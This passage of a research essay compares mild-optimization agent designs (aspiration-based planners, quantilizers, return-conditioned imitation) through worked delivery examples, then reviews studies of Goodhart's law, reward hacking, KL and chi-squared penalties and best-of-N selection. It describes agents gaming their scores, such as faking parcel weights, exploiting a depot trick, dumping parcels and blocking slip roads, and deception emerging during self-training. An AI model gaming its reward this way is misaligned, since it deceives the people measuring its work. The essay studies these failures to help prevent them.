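An example from *Aspiration-based Q-learning* illustrates the trade-off. The target is 10, and the first action gives a reward of 15 or 1 with equal probability. A reward of 15 ends the run. An agent that subtracts each reward from its target would then need −5 more, which is impossible, so it ends with 15. After a reward of 1, it needs 9 more and gets them. Suppose it could also have settled for any smaller amount at that point. A planner that rescales would then get only 4 more, so that its average return is 10.

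| Rule | Returns | Average | Average squared miss | Chance of at least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 15 or 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Rescaling | 15 or 5 | 10 | 25 | 50% |

The source presents this as a failure of subtraction, which is right if the agent is meant to meet the target on average. An operator who cared about each run would prefer subtraction, because it always reaches the target and halves the average squared deviation from it.

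A quantilizer that draws a whole policy at the start has no target return to reach, so it keeps following that policy even after bad luck.

### The blocked road under other designs

In the urgent parcel example, the road was blocked on 10% of days. The recorded drivers took the pavement 1% of the time, whether or not the road was blocked, so they delivered the parcel on 90.1% of days.

A quantilizer's policy covers both clear and blocked days. Suppose the drivers chose independently for clear and blocked roads, so that 1% of their policies take the pavement when the road is blocked. Those policies always deliver, while the rest deliver on 90% of days. With q = 0.901, the quantilizer raises the share of the better policies from 1% to 1.11% and keeps the others in the same proportions to one another. It takes the pavement with the road clear on 0.9% of all days and with the road blocked on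 0.11%, or 1.01% in total.

A planner with an aspiration of 90.1% expected deliveries starts with a feasible range from 90% to 100%, so its aspiration lies one hundredth of the way up. At a blocked road the range is 0% to 100%, and rescaling gives a new aspiration of 1%. The planner therefore takes the pavement on 1% of blocked days. If it prefers the ordinary action whenever both actions deliver, it takes the pavement on 0.1% of all days. If it had carried the 90.1% forward unchanged, it would have taken the pavement on about 90% of blocked days.

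| Agent | Deliveries | Days on the pavement | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 90.1% | 1% | £10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.901 | 90.1% | 1.01% | £10.11 |
| Planner, aspiration 90.1% | 90.1% | 0.1% | £1 |
| Return-conditioned, "deliver" | 100% | 10.9% | £109 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 10.9% | £109 |
| Planner, aspiration 100% | 100% | 10% | £100 |

For the return-conditioned agent, 0.901 is the share of recorded runs that met the command. For the quantilizer it is the fraction of policies kept, and for the first planner it is the average the planner has to achieve. Comparing them at this shared setting makes the return-conditioned agent look a hundred times as harmful as the planner. Most of that difference arises because the agent delivers more parcels, and every delivery on a blocked road requires using the pavement.

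When the three agents deliver equally often, they take the pavement on nearly the same share of days. If every parcel is delivered, the return-conditioned agent and the quantilizer behave identically, and the planner takes the pavement on 0.9% fewer days because it doesn't copy the drivers' habit of using it when roads are clear. The difference is similar at intermediate delivery rates. To deliver on 95% of days, an operator could give the "deliver" command on about half of all days and let the agent imitate the drivers on the rest, or use a quantilizer with q = 0.02. Either way, the van takes the pavement on 5.9% of days, compared with 5% for the planner.

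The planner's advantage depends on its preference for the ordinary action, because the opposite preference would put it on the pavement on 90.1% of days. The imitators can't take the pavement that often on clear roads, because the drivers seldom did.

The designs also differ in how well operators can foresee the risk. An operator who sets q to 0.01 knows that harm could become a hundred times as common. An operator who commands "deliver", which nine in ten recorded runs achieved, would expect harm to become at most 11% more common, but would get the same behaviour as the first operator.

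### When every run has to be accurate

Meeting the target on average is enough when gains and losses cancel out. Heitzig and his co-authors imagine a household that eats 21 apples a week and wants about five in reserve. When x apples are left, the household asks its robot for 21 + (5 − x). If the robot brings three too few this week, next week's request goes up by three, so the stock stays near the intended level even though the number of apples from each trip varies.

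A delivery company with many vans is in a similar position. If luck is independent from shift to shift, the average of 1,000 shifts varies about 1/32 as much as a single shift. But averaging across vans doesn't reduce the effect of a snowstorm that stops them all on the same day.

For a drug dose, errors in opposite directions don't cancel, because a double dose for one patient doesn't help another who got none. The same is true of a budget if the customer cannot pay more than the agreed amount. *Double Check My Desired Return* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another paper on their agent Doctor, gives three examples of where accurate targets matter: treatment tailored to a patient, teaching software that matches a student's level, and game opponents of a chosen skill. The last two are convincing, since nobody wants an opponent who is far too weak in half the games and unbeatable in the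 rest. The treatment example is less convincing, because the commanded return in their simulated clinic measured benefit to the patient. A patient has no reason to want exactly 40% of the possible benefit, unless asking for less also reduces adverse events.

Meeting a target in every run can require drastic action that meeting it on average does not. In the earlier shift with ten parcels and ten roads, a van that never takes the pavement delivers nine parcels on average, but it delivers at least nine on only 74% of shifts. To deliver at least nine on every shift, it has to take the pavement at every blocked road but one. On average, that means 0.35 pavement drives and a hidden cost of about £349 per shift. Guaranteeing at least eight lowers the hidden cost to about £85, but the van still has to take the pavement on some shifts.

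Such a van also has to remember whether it has already missed a parcel. An agent that aims only for an average never needs to remember what it has earned, because, as Dima and colleagues note, every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same expected total.

Ávila Pires and colleagues study goals that concern the whole distribution of returns, including returns close to a target. For many of these goals, no policy based only on the current situation is optimal. They therefore add a number called the "stock" to the situation. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus all the rewards so far. With a starting value of −100, a van that has scanned 30 parcels has a stock of −70. This is its return-to-go with the sign reversed, and the agent aims to finish with a stock near zero. They prove that for many goals the agent needs only the situation and the stock, not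 a fuller history. In the video game Pong, one trained agent could reach different specific scores on request.

Their agent optimizes its goal directly, so it isn't tied to recorded behaviour. This matters when harmful behaviour also hits the target precisely. In the fleet scored by weight, an agent that minimizes the average squared miss from a target of 100 would fake the weights every time, because faking reduces that average from 100 to 0.01. A return-conditioned agent given an exact command of 100 would fake them about half the time. An agent that only has to average 100 gains nothing by faking.

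### How a planner can limit variance

A planner can calculate how much its total will vary by working backwards, as it does for the expected total. Let V(s′) be the expected remaining total from the next state, M(s′) the expected square of that total, and δ the change at the current step. Since (δ + rest)² = δ² + 2δ × rest + rest², the formulas given by Dima and colleagues become, for one measure:

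M(s, a) = E[δ² + 2δV(s′) + M(s′)]

variance after action a = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total after action a. The calculation depends on how the planner will choose later, but the basic algorithm makes each choice only when it reaches the state in question. Dima and colleagues therefore give a version that computes all action probabilities in advance.

Heitzig gives a cheaper rule as a simple illustration: prefer actions whose aspiration is close to the current one. He expects this to reduce variance as a tendency. The apple example, with its aspiration of 2.5, is an exception:

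| Plan | Average apples | Variance | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk five times in six and buy three, otherwise stay at home | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Take public transport and aim for 3.75 on arrival | 2.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Always walk and buy three | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |

Public transport has an aspiration of exactly 2.5, so the one-step rule ranks it first, even though its variance is more than three times that of the first plan. The rule does not account for the risk of arriving late because it looks only one step ahead. The last plan comes closest to the target in every run, but it breaks the guarantee about the average because the shop sells apples in threes and no single trip can yield 2.5 apples.

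Heitzig advises against choosing the plan with the least variance outright. Near the end of a task, only one action may still lead to the exact total, so safety criteria can't affect the choice. If the robot has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day, it may do almost anything at first and then have to pick six a day at the end. Many members of his project also believe that some randomness makes an agent safer. He suggests choosing actions at random with probabilities proportional to e^(−β × score), where the score measures the expected variation and a small β keeps the choice fairly random.

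An operator could instead limit how much the total varies, such as by requiring at least a 90% chance of delivering between 95 and 105 parcels, and let the planner choose any policy that meets the limit. The operator could also treat the squared difference between the final total and the target as a second measure and cap its expected value. Both methods require the state to include the running total, which multiplies the number of states the planner has to consider.

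Heitzig and his co-authors sketch an even more detailed request for the household's apples. The stock after shopping should average 26, with a standard deviation of at most 3, and the stock should fall below 10 in no more than 5% of cases. They add that the fifth percentile of the number of surviving humans should be at least 8 billion, which would still allow a catastrophe in nearly one run in twenty.

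## Behaviour taken from data or chosen by a planner

Many ways of behaving will meet a target, however precisely an operator states it. For example, an agent can average 100 scans by making only honest rounds or by sometimes using the depot trick. The SatisfIA project wants designers to use this freedom to make agents safer.

A return-conditioned policy and a quantilizer both choose between behaviours according to how often the recorded drivers behaved in each way. A planner needs a further rule, which its designers have to write. The first premise of the argument for a moderate command, that the recorded behaviour is acceptably safe, therefore matters most for agents that take their behaviour from data. A planner depends instead on whether its rules are good enough.

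### Norms that the score leaves out

The main reason to let an agent inherit people's behaviour is that people follow standards the score doesn't measure. In Marks's example, if the people in the records never knocked over a vase because they knew that nobody wants broken vases, an agent trained to imitate them is unlikely to knock one over either, whatever the score rewards. Nobody has to list the harm in advance. Delivery drivers, for instance, avoid many things that their company would never think to forbid, such as parking across the doors of a fire station.

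Marks compared this with two ways of making a picture of a cat. If a program adjusts an image to maximize a classifier's score for "cat", the result is a jumble of whiskers and fur. A generative model given the caption "cat" produces an ordinary-looking cat.

However, a clean record is limited evidence of safety. If no vase breaks in 1,000 recorded shifts, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000, and commanding a return that one run in ten reached could raise it to 3%. The records also don't show why no vase broke. The drivers may have been careful, or they may never have delivered to a house with a vase in the hall.

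Marks limited his proposal to tasks where people can demonstrate a safe baseline, even an incompetent one. He thought this plausible for tending a kitchen or running a company, but was less sure about managing a smart power grid.

### A decision rule that people can inspect

SatisfIA's members worry that training could produce a decision rule nobody chose. One of their working hypotheses is that designers must hard-code the rule an agent uses to pick actions. A separate world model predicts what each action would lead to, and the fixed rule uses those predictions to select an action. This design excludes Decision Transformer, in which a single trained network does both jobs.

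The case for this separation is that people can examine both the written rule and the plan before the agent acts, and can prove theorems about the rule, such as the guarantee on the expected total. One member of the project suggested that the most powerful systems might need a human jury to approve their plans. An operator can test a return-conditioned network as often as they like, but it produces no plan for a jury to review.

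However, checking the rule doesn't reveal errors in the world model. A planner whose rule correctly forbids collisions and nothing else will still drive along the pavement if its model predicts that pavements are always empty. The project presents its hypotheses as assumptions to explore, not as results.

### Safety criteria that name no particular harm

Another of the project's hypotheses is that designers can find useful safety criteria that hardly depend on human values, such as how much the agent changes its environment. If such criteria worked, a planner could avoid many harms that nobody had listed.

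The simplest ones try to keep the agent away from extremes. One favours actions that leave the aspiration near the middle of the range of totals still possible. Another favours actions with a small immediate effect on the total. The project worked out what each would do to a robot that needs 14 apples within a week and can pick or eat up to six a day:

| Criterion | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
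|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspiration near the middle | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small immediate effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Picking two apples a day would avoid extremes altogether, but both criteria evaluate only one step ahead. Adding the two scores doesn't help much, since the robot still picks six apples on the first day.

Dima and colleagues describe a criterion that looks further ahead, the "disordering potential" of a situation. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from there, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The planner works backwards from the end of the task, where H is zero:

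H(s, a) = E[−log P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

H(s) = log Σₐ e^H(s, a)

If each action has only one possible result, e^H(s) is the number of action sequences open to the agent. H(s) is log 1,000, or about 6.9, for a van with 1,000 possible routes ahead of it, and log 2, or about 0.7, for a van that can only stop or drive on. A planner that prefers low H(s) therefore chooses actions that leave it few options.

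The formula counts possible futures but doesn't measure how bad they are. A robot in a library that can choose among 1,000 harmless books scores 6.9, while a robot beside a valve that would flood a town scores only 0.7, because it can only open the valve or leave it shut. The first term also counts unpredictability caused by other people, so an agent could lower the score by locking its colleagues in the depot. A smaller technical problem is that the formula adds log 2 for a second button that does exactly what the first one does, even though Dima and colleagues define the quantity by the unpredictability of states.

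Another far-sighted criterion limits change directly, by measuring how far the final state is likely to be from the initial one. Which changes count as large depends on the measure of distance. If it adds up how far objects have moved, a parcel delivered across town counts as a bigger change than a vase broken where it stood. The criterion leaves out harm that the agent repairs before the end. It also includes changes made by other people, which gives the agent a reason to reverse them.

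Because any set of criteria may leave something out, the project advises against always choosing the action with the best score. It suggests drawing actions at random, with better scores making an action more likely. Dima and colleagues add that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That depends on which actions the agent draws from. If only two actions are acceptable and one is driving on the pavement, an agent that draws evenly will choose the pavement half the time.

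Repetition makes this worse. One suggested setting fixes the odds of choosing the best action over the worst, however far apart their scores are. If a trip passes 100 junctions with two possible turns at each, and the odds favour the better turn by 100 to 1, the agent takes the worse turn at least once on 63% of its trips. The project also suggests discarding all actions with poor scores before the draw, which would prevent these wrong turns if the scores reflect the danger.

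These criteria remain mostly untested. Dima and colleagues' experiments concern the search for reference policies. The project promised a later post on far-sighted criteria, but its sequence of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, still did not include one in January 2026.

### Bad records, unlisted harms and new situations

Bad behaviour in the records is a bigger problem for an imitator than for a planner. In the fleet where 4% of drivers disconnected the speed limiter, a command for exactly 100 scans raised that share to 12%. A planner that uses the same records only to learn what each action leads to has no tendency to copy the drivers, but false records can mislead it badly. If the speeding drivers never reported their collisions, its model will predict that speeding is safe, and even a planner with a strict limit on collisions may speed on every shift.

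But behaviour taken from data is usually safer than a planner's when nobody has listed the harm. Suppose two routes earn the same score, and the shorter one crosses a school playground that the map marks as open ground. If one recorded driver in 1,000 used it, a return-conditioned policy uses it equally rarely. A planner that doesn't measure danger to children doesn't penalise the playground route, and would take it every day if its selection criterion favoured short journeys.

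When a bridge closes for the first time, the records contain no example to imitate. A planner can work out a new route if its model covers closed bridges. Marks hoped that imitators would at least behave predictably in such cases. He noted that DALL-E 2, an image generator, produced normal-looking pictures from gibberish, and that the language model GPT-3 tried to continue nonsense in a normal way. He called this weak evidence, and it is very weak for a van, which should not drive onto a closed bridge as it normally would. He also imagined a network that had learned to imitate people by planning three steps ahead. If it planned four steps ahead in a new situation, its behaviour might change in ways people would find unintuitive.

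Taking behaviour from data seems safer for ordinary delivery rounds, where there are plenty of records from decent drivers. Planning seems safer where the records are bad or irrelevant, as long as the designers can name the main harms and the world model predicts them.

### A planner that stays close to the records

Designers can combine the two approaches. Dima and colleagues suggest that a planner could prefer actions close to a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks. They measure closeness by the KL divergence (the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio), summed over the steps of a run.

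The blocked road from the urgent parcel example shows the effect. The drivers used the pavement 1% of the time, and the road was blocked on 10% of days. In the table, one planner takes the ordinary action whenever it can, and the other matches the drivers' behaviour as closely as possible.

| Required deliveries | Days on the pavement, ordinary action preferred | Days on the pavement, closest to the drivers | Divergence of the closest policy |
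|---|---|---|---|
| 90.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 0 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.9% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 10% | 10.9% | 0.46 |

In the last row, the policy closest to the drivers is exactly the return-conditioned policy for the command "deliver". Like the drivers, it sometimes uses the pavement when the road is clear, but the operator no longer relies on the planner's other preferences being right.

An operator could also cap the divergence. With a cap of 0.2, the planner would accept a request for 95% of deliveries but reject one for 100%, because delivering every time requires behaviour too unlike the drivers'. A return-conditioned policy gives no such warning, because nine in ten recorded runs met the command "deliver".

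The cap can still allow rare disasters. Taking a one-in-a-million action on one day in 1,000 adds only 0.014 to the divergence. Dima and colleagues propose closeness as one preference among several, not as a cap.

The random draw can weaken this preference further. If the agent considers only the current step and no other criterion, an action that the drivers took with probability p gets a weight of p^β, where β controls how strongly the criterion affects the draw. With β = 1, the agent takes each action as often as the drivers did. With β = 1/2 and only two possible actions, the agent takes an action 9% of the time if the drivers took it 1% of the time. The project favours a small β because it makes the agent more random, but this also makes the agent behave less like people.

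### When the agent's own runs become its data

An agent resembles its demonstrators only while it learns from their records. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, trained a return-conditioned agent on existing data and then let it practise. They kept a store of whole runs, initially the highest-scoring ones in the data. They labelled each new run with the return it had earned and used it to replace the oldest run in the store. If the store holds 100 runs, none of the original ones remain after 100 new runs.

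This procedure is a poor fit for a moderate command. If the store starts with the best tenth of the records, the behaviour in them may already be ten times as common as in the full set, and the store may contain no run with a moderate return.

Zheng and colleagues also require the agent's actions to keep a minimum average randomness so that it explores. The agent draws continuous actions from bell curves, which give some probability to every range of steering angles, including those no driver used. Marks described the requirement as forcing the agent to imitate people imperfectly. He thought an agent that imitates its data more closely is probably safer but discovers less.

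Repeated selection also loosens the limit on harm. If an agent keeps the top fraction q of its latest runs in each round and imitates their whole strategies exactly, a strategy can become at most 1/q times as common each round, and at most q⁻ᵏ times as common after k rounds. With q = 1/2, an exploit that starts in 1% of runs and always scores highest doubles in frequency each round, reaching 32% after five rounds and 100% after seven.

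Several mildly selective rounds can be better than one highly selective round with the same overall limit, because a risky choice has to be lucky in every round. Among the drivers who split evenly between the steady motorway (110 scans) and the risky back lanes (70 or 130), copying the best quarter of shifts lowered the average from 105 to 100. Two rounds that each keep the best half can also make a behaviour at most four times as common, but the average stays at 105 because each round selects equal numbers of motorway and lane drivers.

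A fixed threshold behaves differently from a moving percentile. Suppose the operator always asks for at least 80 scans. Careful driving makes up half the original records and the exploit makes up 1%. Both always reach 80 scans, while every other strategy sometimes falls short. Repeated selection removes the unreliable strategies but keeps the ratio of careful driving to the exploit at 50 to 1, so the exploit's share rises towards 1/51, or about 2%, and never exceeds it.

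The moving percentile, which Marks preferred, makes sense if the agent is supposed to keep improving. For mild optimization, the fixed threshold looks safer because selection stops once every run meets it, but this depends on some acceptable strategy meeting it reliably. If only the exploit does, it will displace the other strategies. Random variation in small samples can also change how often each strategy is used. In the blocked-road example, the van drives on the pavement every time after a single round.

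### From repeated imitation to ordinary reinforcement learning

The more often programmers refresh the data, the closer repeated imitation comes to ordinary score-seeking. Russo proves that the two coincide if the programmer collects fresh runs after every small adjustment of the network. The proof is short for a task with one move. Let π(a) be the network's probability of action a, let Q(a) be the chance that the action succeeds, and let ρ be the overall chance of success. The runs come from a policy π₀ with a success rate of ρ₀, so the loss on the successful ones is:

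ℓ(π) = −Σ [π₀(a) Q(a) / ρ₀] log π(a)

A small change dπ in the probabilities changes the loss by −Σ [π₀(a) Q(a) / ρ₀] dπ(a)/π(a). At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the two cancel:

dℓ = −(1/ρ₀) Σ Q(a) dπ(a) = −dρ/ρ₀

The direction that lowers the imitation loss fastest therefore also raises the success rate fastest. If the programmer refreshes the data after every such update, the result is REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a network in whichever direction most increases its average reward. Russo's proof also covers tasks with many steps.

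The result of training depends on whether the data stay fixed. In the example of the 1,000 drivers and the command for exactly 100, a network trained on fixed data settles at about 9% cheating, however long training continues. With fresh data after every step, training with the same loss moves it towards cheating on every shift. An operator who is told only that an agent "imitates successful runs" can't tell which of these to expect.

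Russo adds that repeated conditioning could stall if the agent settles on a poor policy, since nothing forces it to explore. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues show that their stability results for nearly deterministic worlds hold both after a finite number of training rounds and in the limit. Those results cover how well the agent reaches its commanded goals, but not how much harm it does along the way.

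Language-model developers use this kind of training widely. They sample answers from a model, keep those with a high reward and train the model to imitate them. Russo calls this a core component of post-training. One of his examples, STaR, trains a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. He also says that DeepSeek used the method to stabilize reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model. These examples show that the method is practical, but not that it is mild, because the developers select for success or high reward rather than a moderate score.

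### Marks's safeguards and experiments

Besides reserving a fixed share of the training data for the original human runs, Marks suggested that people could keep giving feedback while the agent trains on its own runs. If deception appeared gradually and intermittently, they could give the first attempts low ratings before it came to look normal in the data. He also hoped to slow changes in the agent's behaviour so that it never gained abilities faster than its reward model learned what people value. Both ideas require people to recognize the bad behaviour, so slowing the changes helps little if the deception looks like honest work.

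He proposed several experiments to find out how quickly the safety of imitation wears off:

- In small grid worlds, people would demonstrate tasks done properly, such as watering tomatoes without the trick of putting a bucket on one's head so that every plant looks watered. The agent would then train on its own runs, and researchers would record which tricks appeared, when, and how suddenly.
- In text summarization, where earlier systems had learned to please a fixed reward model with summaries that people disliked, researchers would measure how soon an imitating agent did the same.
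- In the Atari game Q\*bert, which has a known trick for unlimited points, they would check whether the agent found it.

Marks wanted to compare the results with those of ordinary reinforcement learning and of training with a KL penalty. It is unclear whether anyone has run these experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested their agent on D4RL, the collection of recorded runs that Yang and Zhang also used. However, they compared scores and did not look for behaviour that the demonstrators would have avoided.

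## Whether a moderate target protects against a flawed score

The remaining untested premise of the argument for a moderate command is that an agent gives up little true value when it earns a moderate score. A van could imitate its recorded drivers perfectly and scan exactly 100 parcels every day, yet leave 40 of them in a hedge, because many of the drivers who reached 100 had done the same.

The general problem is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, or how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. If the tail is light, like that of a bell curve, huge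 errors are so rare that they hardly ever matter, but if it is heavy, they occur often enough to dominate the highest scores.

Whether a moderate target protects against a flaw also depends on which scores the flaw can produce. The depot trick earns 200 scans, so an operator who asks for exactly 100 will rarely select it. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum essay, uses the term "extremal Goodhart" for errors that take over as an agent pushes towards the highest scores. But a driver who dumps parcels in a hedge can dump five or fifty, and so can reach almost any score.

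### A hack worth ten points and a hack worth two

In an invented example, the true value of a run follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score equals the true value, except in 0.1% of runs, where a hack adds 10. Results don't depend on luck, so an agent that copies a run gets the same result.

| Target | Hacked runs, exact target | Average true value | Hacked runs, threshold | Average true value |
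|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost none | 2.0 | 4.2% | 2.3 |
| 3 | almost none | 3.0 | 43% | 1.9 |
| 4 | almost none | 4.0 | 97% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 96% | −3.6 | almost all | 0.0 |
| 8 | almost all | −2.0 | almost all | 0.1 |

A hacked run scores exactly 2 only if its true value is −8, which practically never happens. But a threshold of 2 admits nearly every hacked run and only 2.3% of honest runs, which makes hacks about 42 times as common. At an exact target of 8, an honest run needs a true value of 8 while a hacked run needs only −2, so the agent does worse than the average recorded run.

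The exact target of 4 looks best in this table, but only about three honest runs in 100,000 score 4 or more. An operator with 1,000 records would probably have no run near 4 to imitate.

Smaller hacks are harder to exclude. If the hack adds k points and the operator commands exactly t, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hack by:

e^(kt − k²/2)

This is greater than 1 for every hack that adds less than twice the target, and greatest when the hack adds exactly the target (k = t). At a target of 2, a hack worth 2 points goes from appearing in 0.1% of runs to about 0.7%, a hack worth 4 stays at 0.1%, and larger hacks become rarer. A threshold of 2 would raise the two-point hack to 2.2% of runs.

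A lower target limits how much more common any hack of this kind can become. With a target of t, the odds of the hack can rise by at most a factor of e^(t²/2), which is 1.6 for a target of 1, 7.4 for 2 and about 3,000 for 4. Only a target of 0, the recorded average, prevents every such hack from becoming more common.

The two-point hack does little damage at a 0.7% share, since the average true value is still 1.99. But small-scale cheating may well be much more common in real records than spectacular cheating. If one recorded run in five used the two-point hack, an exact target of 2 would raise its share to 65%, and the average true value would be 0.7.

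### Discriminating power and correlation

Russo's Proposition 7.1, which gave the effect of a threshold in the example with 100 options, applies to any proxy for success. Let Q(a) be the chance that action a truly succeeds and P(a) the chance that it meets the proxy. Write Q̄ and P̄ for their averages over the recorded policy π₀. An agent that imitates the runs that met the proxy takes each action P(a)/P̄ times as often as before, so its average true advantage is:

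gain = Σ π₀(a) × [P(a)/P̄] × [Q(a) − Q̄]
= [sd(P)/P̄] × correlation(P, Q) × sd(Q)

Here sd is the standard deviation across recorded actions. The factor sd(P)/P̄ is the proxy's discriminating power, or how sharply it separates actions. For an agent that imitates true successes, the correlation is 1 and the gain is sd(Q)²/Q̄. Dividing the proxy's gain by this one gives Russo's proposition that the proxy's relative benefit is the correlation times the ratio of the proxy's discriminating power to that of true success.

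The same calculation works for the ten-point hack, with whole runs in place of actions and true value in place of the chance of success:

| Threshold | Discriminating power | Correlation with true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.660 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.354 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 20.6 | 0.091 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 helps because the gain in discriminating power outweighs the loss of correlation. The correlation falls faster above about 2.4. This failure differs from the one in Russo's bandit, where a high threshold favoured volatile strategies, because here the score itself is wrong.

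An operator can calculate the discriminating power from the recorded scores, but measuring the correlation requires checking the true value of some runs. The choice of runs matters, because a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no hacks, while a sample of 100 runs that scored at least 2 should contain about four.

### Limits on how far an agent may move

Most research on flawed scores studies limits on how far an agent can move from a base policy while it pursues a high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines KL penalties in training language models on human feedback. It proves that if the error in the score has a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the base policy close to zero, but their true value is no higher than the base policy's.

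Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for large x. An agent that makes an error above a million in one run out of 100,000 gains at least 10 points on average, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the error followed a standard normal distribution instead, making errors that large equally often would require a divergence of about five million.

Kwa and colleagues obtained similar results for an agent that selects runs scoring above a threshold, which they note could model a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random. As the threshold rises, average true value can grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, but it returns to the base average if the error is heavy-tailed enough. These results concern thresholds that keep rising, so a moderate threshold may still do well in either case.

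Light tails don't help much if the error depends on true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad runs but noisy for ordinary ones. A very high threshold then selects ordinary runs with lucky errors. (They say the average true value approaches zero, but it actually approaches one, the top of the ordinary range.) *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes another case where the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. As the threshold rises, the average value of the goal falls to zero, faster when the error's tail is lighter.

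Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with an unusually high score found little to exploit. Using the best result 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average score, at a KL divergence of 13.35. But other researchers had found that too much optimization lowers quality even with a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the score's error and the answer's true value are not independent.

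Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that designers choose proxies that work for ordinary behaviour. They define a proxy as a score that correlates with true reward under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimizes the proxy and ends up with less true reward than the base policy. If r is the correlation, they prove that:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

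The formula measures each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence from that policy. In the example of the ten-point hack, the correlation across all runs is 0.95. For a threshold of 2, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.66, and the actual gain is 2.3. For thresholds of 3 and 4, it doesn't guarantee any gain. A score can therefore correlate very well with true value in the records and still be unsafe to optimize strongly.

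Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents to maximize the proxy minus a penalty based on this formula. The penalty applies to how often the agent reaches each situation and takes each action there (its occupancy), because small changes in individual actions can add up over a long task. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, the agent's cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway moved freely. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, and higher is better.

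| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking in all five tasks, though its advantage on the language model was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. These results are for whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward, and an operator with only a proxy could not select the strength this way. In the pandemic task, an agent trained on the true reward reached −2.65, so the penalized agents missed most of the possible improvement.

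Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak against the worst reward that fits the known correlation. They train the agent to do well under that worst reward, which leads to a slightly different objective:

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

They report better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments, but in the hack example their formula raises the guaranteed gain at a threshold of 2 only from 0.66 to 0.67. Neither guarantee covers agents that do things the base policy never does, because the correlation carries no information about the true reward in those cases.

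### Picking the best of many answers

A simple way to improve a language model's answers is to generate N samples and pick the one with the highest score. This method is subject to the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested it with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which generated up to 512 answers to each question. A reward model picked the best-scoring answer, and the true measure of success was whether that answer was correct.

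They also tried a remedy called caution, in which a second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted the prediction error from the score to penalize those answers. In a third version, the program ignored the score and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512.

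| Test | Score only | Score with caution | Caution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

When the score alone picked the answer, choosing from more candidates eventually made the answers worse, and on BigBench-Hard it made almost all of them wrong. Caution reduced the damage in every test. The second network had trained only on GSM8K, yet on the other two tests caution alone did better than caution combined with the score. On those two tests, the reward model seems to have been a worse guide than a preference for typical answers. Yu and colleagues used only one small model for these results, so larger models may behave differently.

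Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. They state a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. As printed, the theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, but it fails for some of them. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality then changes direction twice, going from 0.40 at N = 1 to 0.61 at N = 3, 0.07 at N = 30 and nearly 1 at N = 10,000. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

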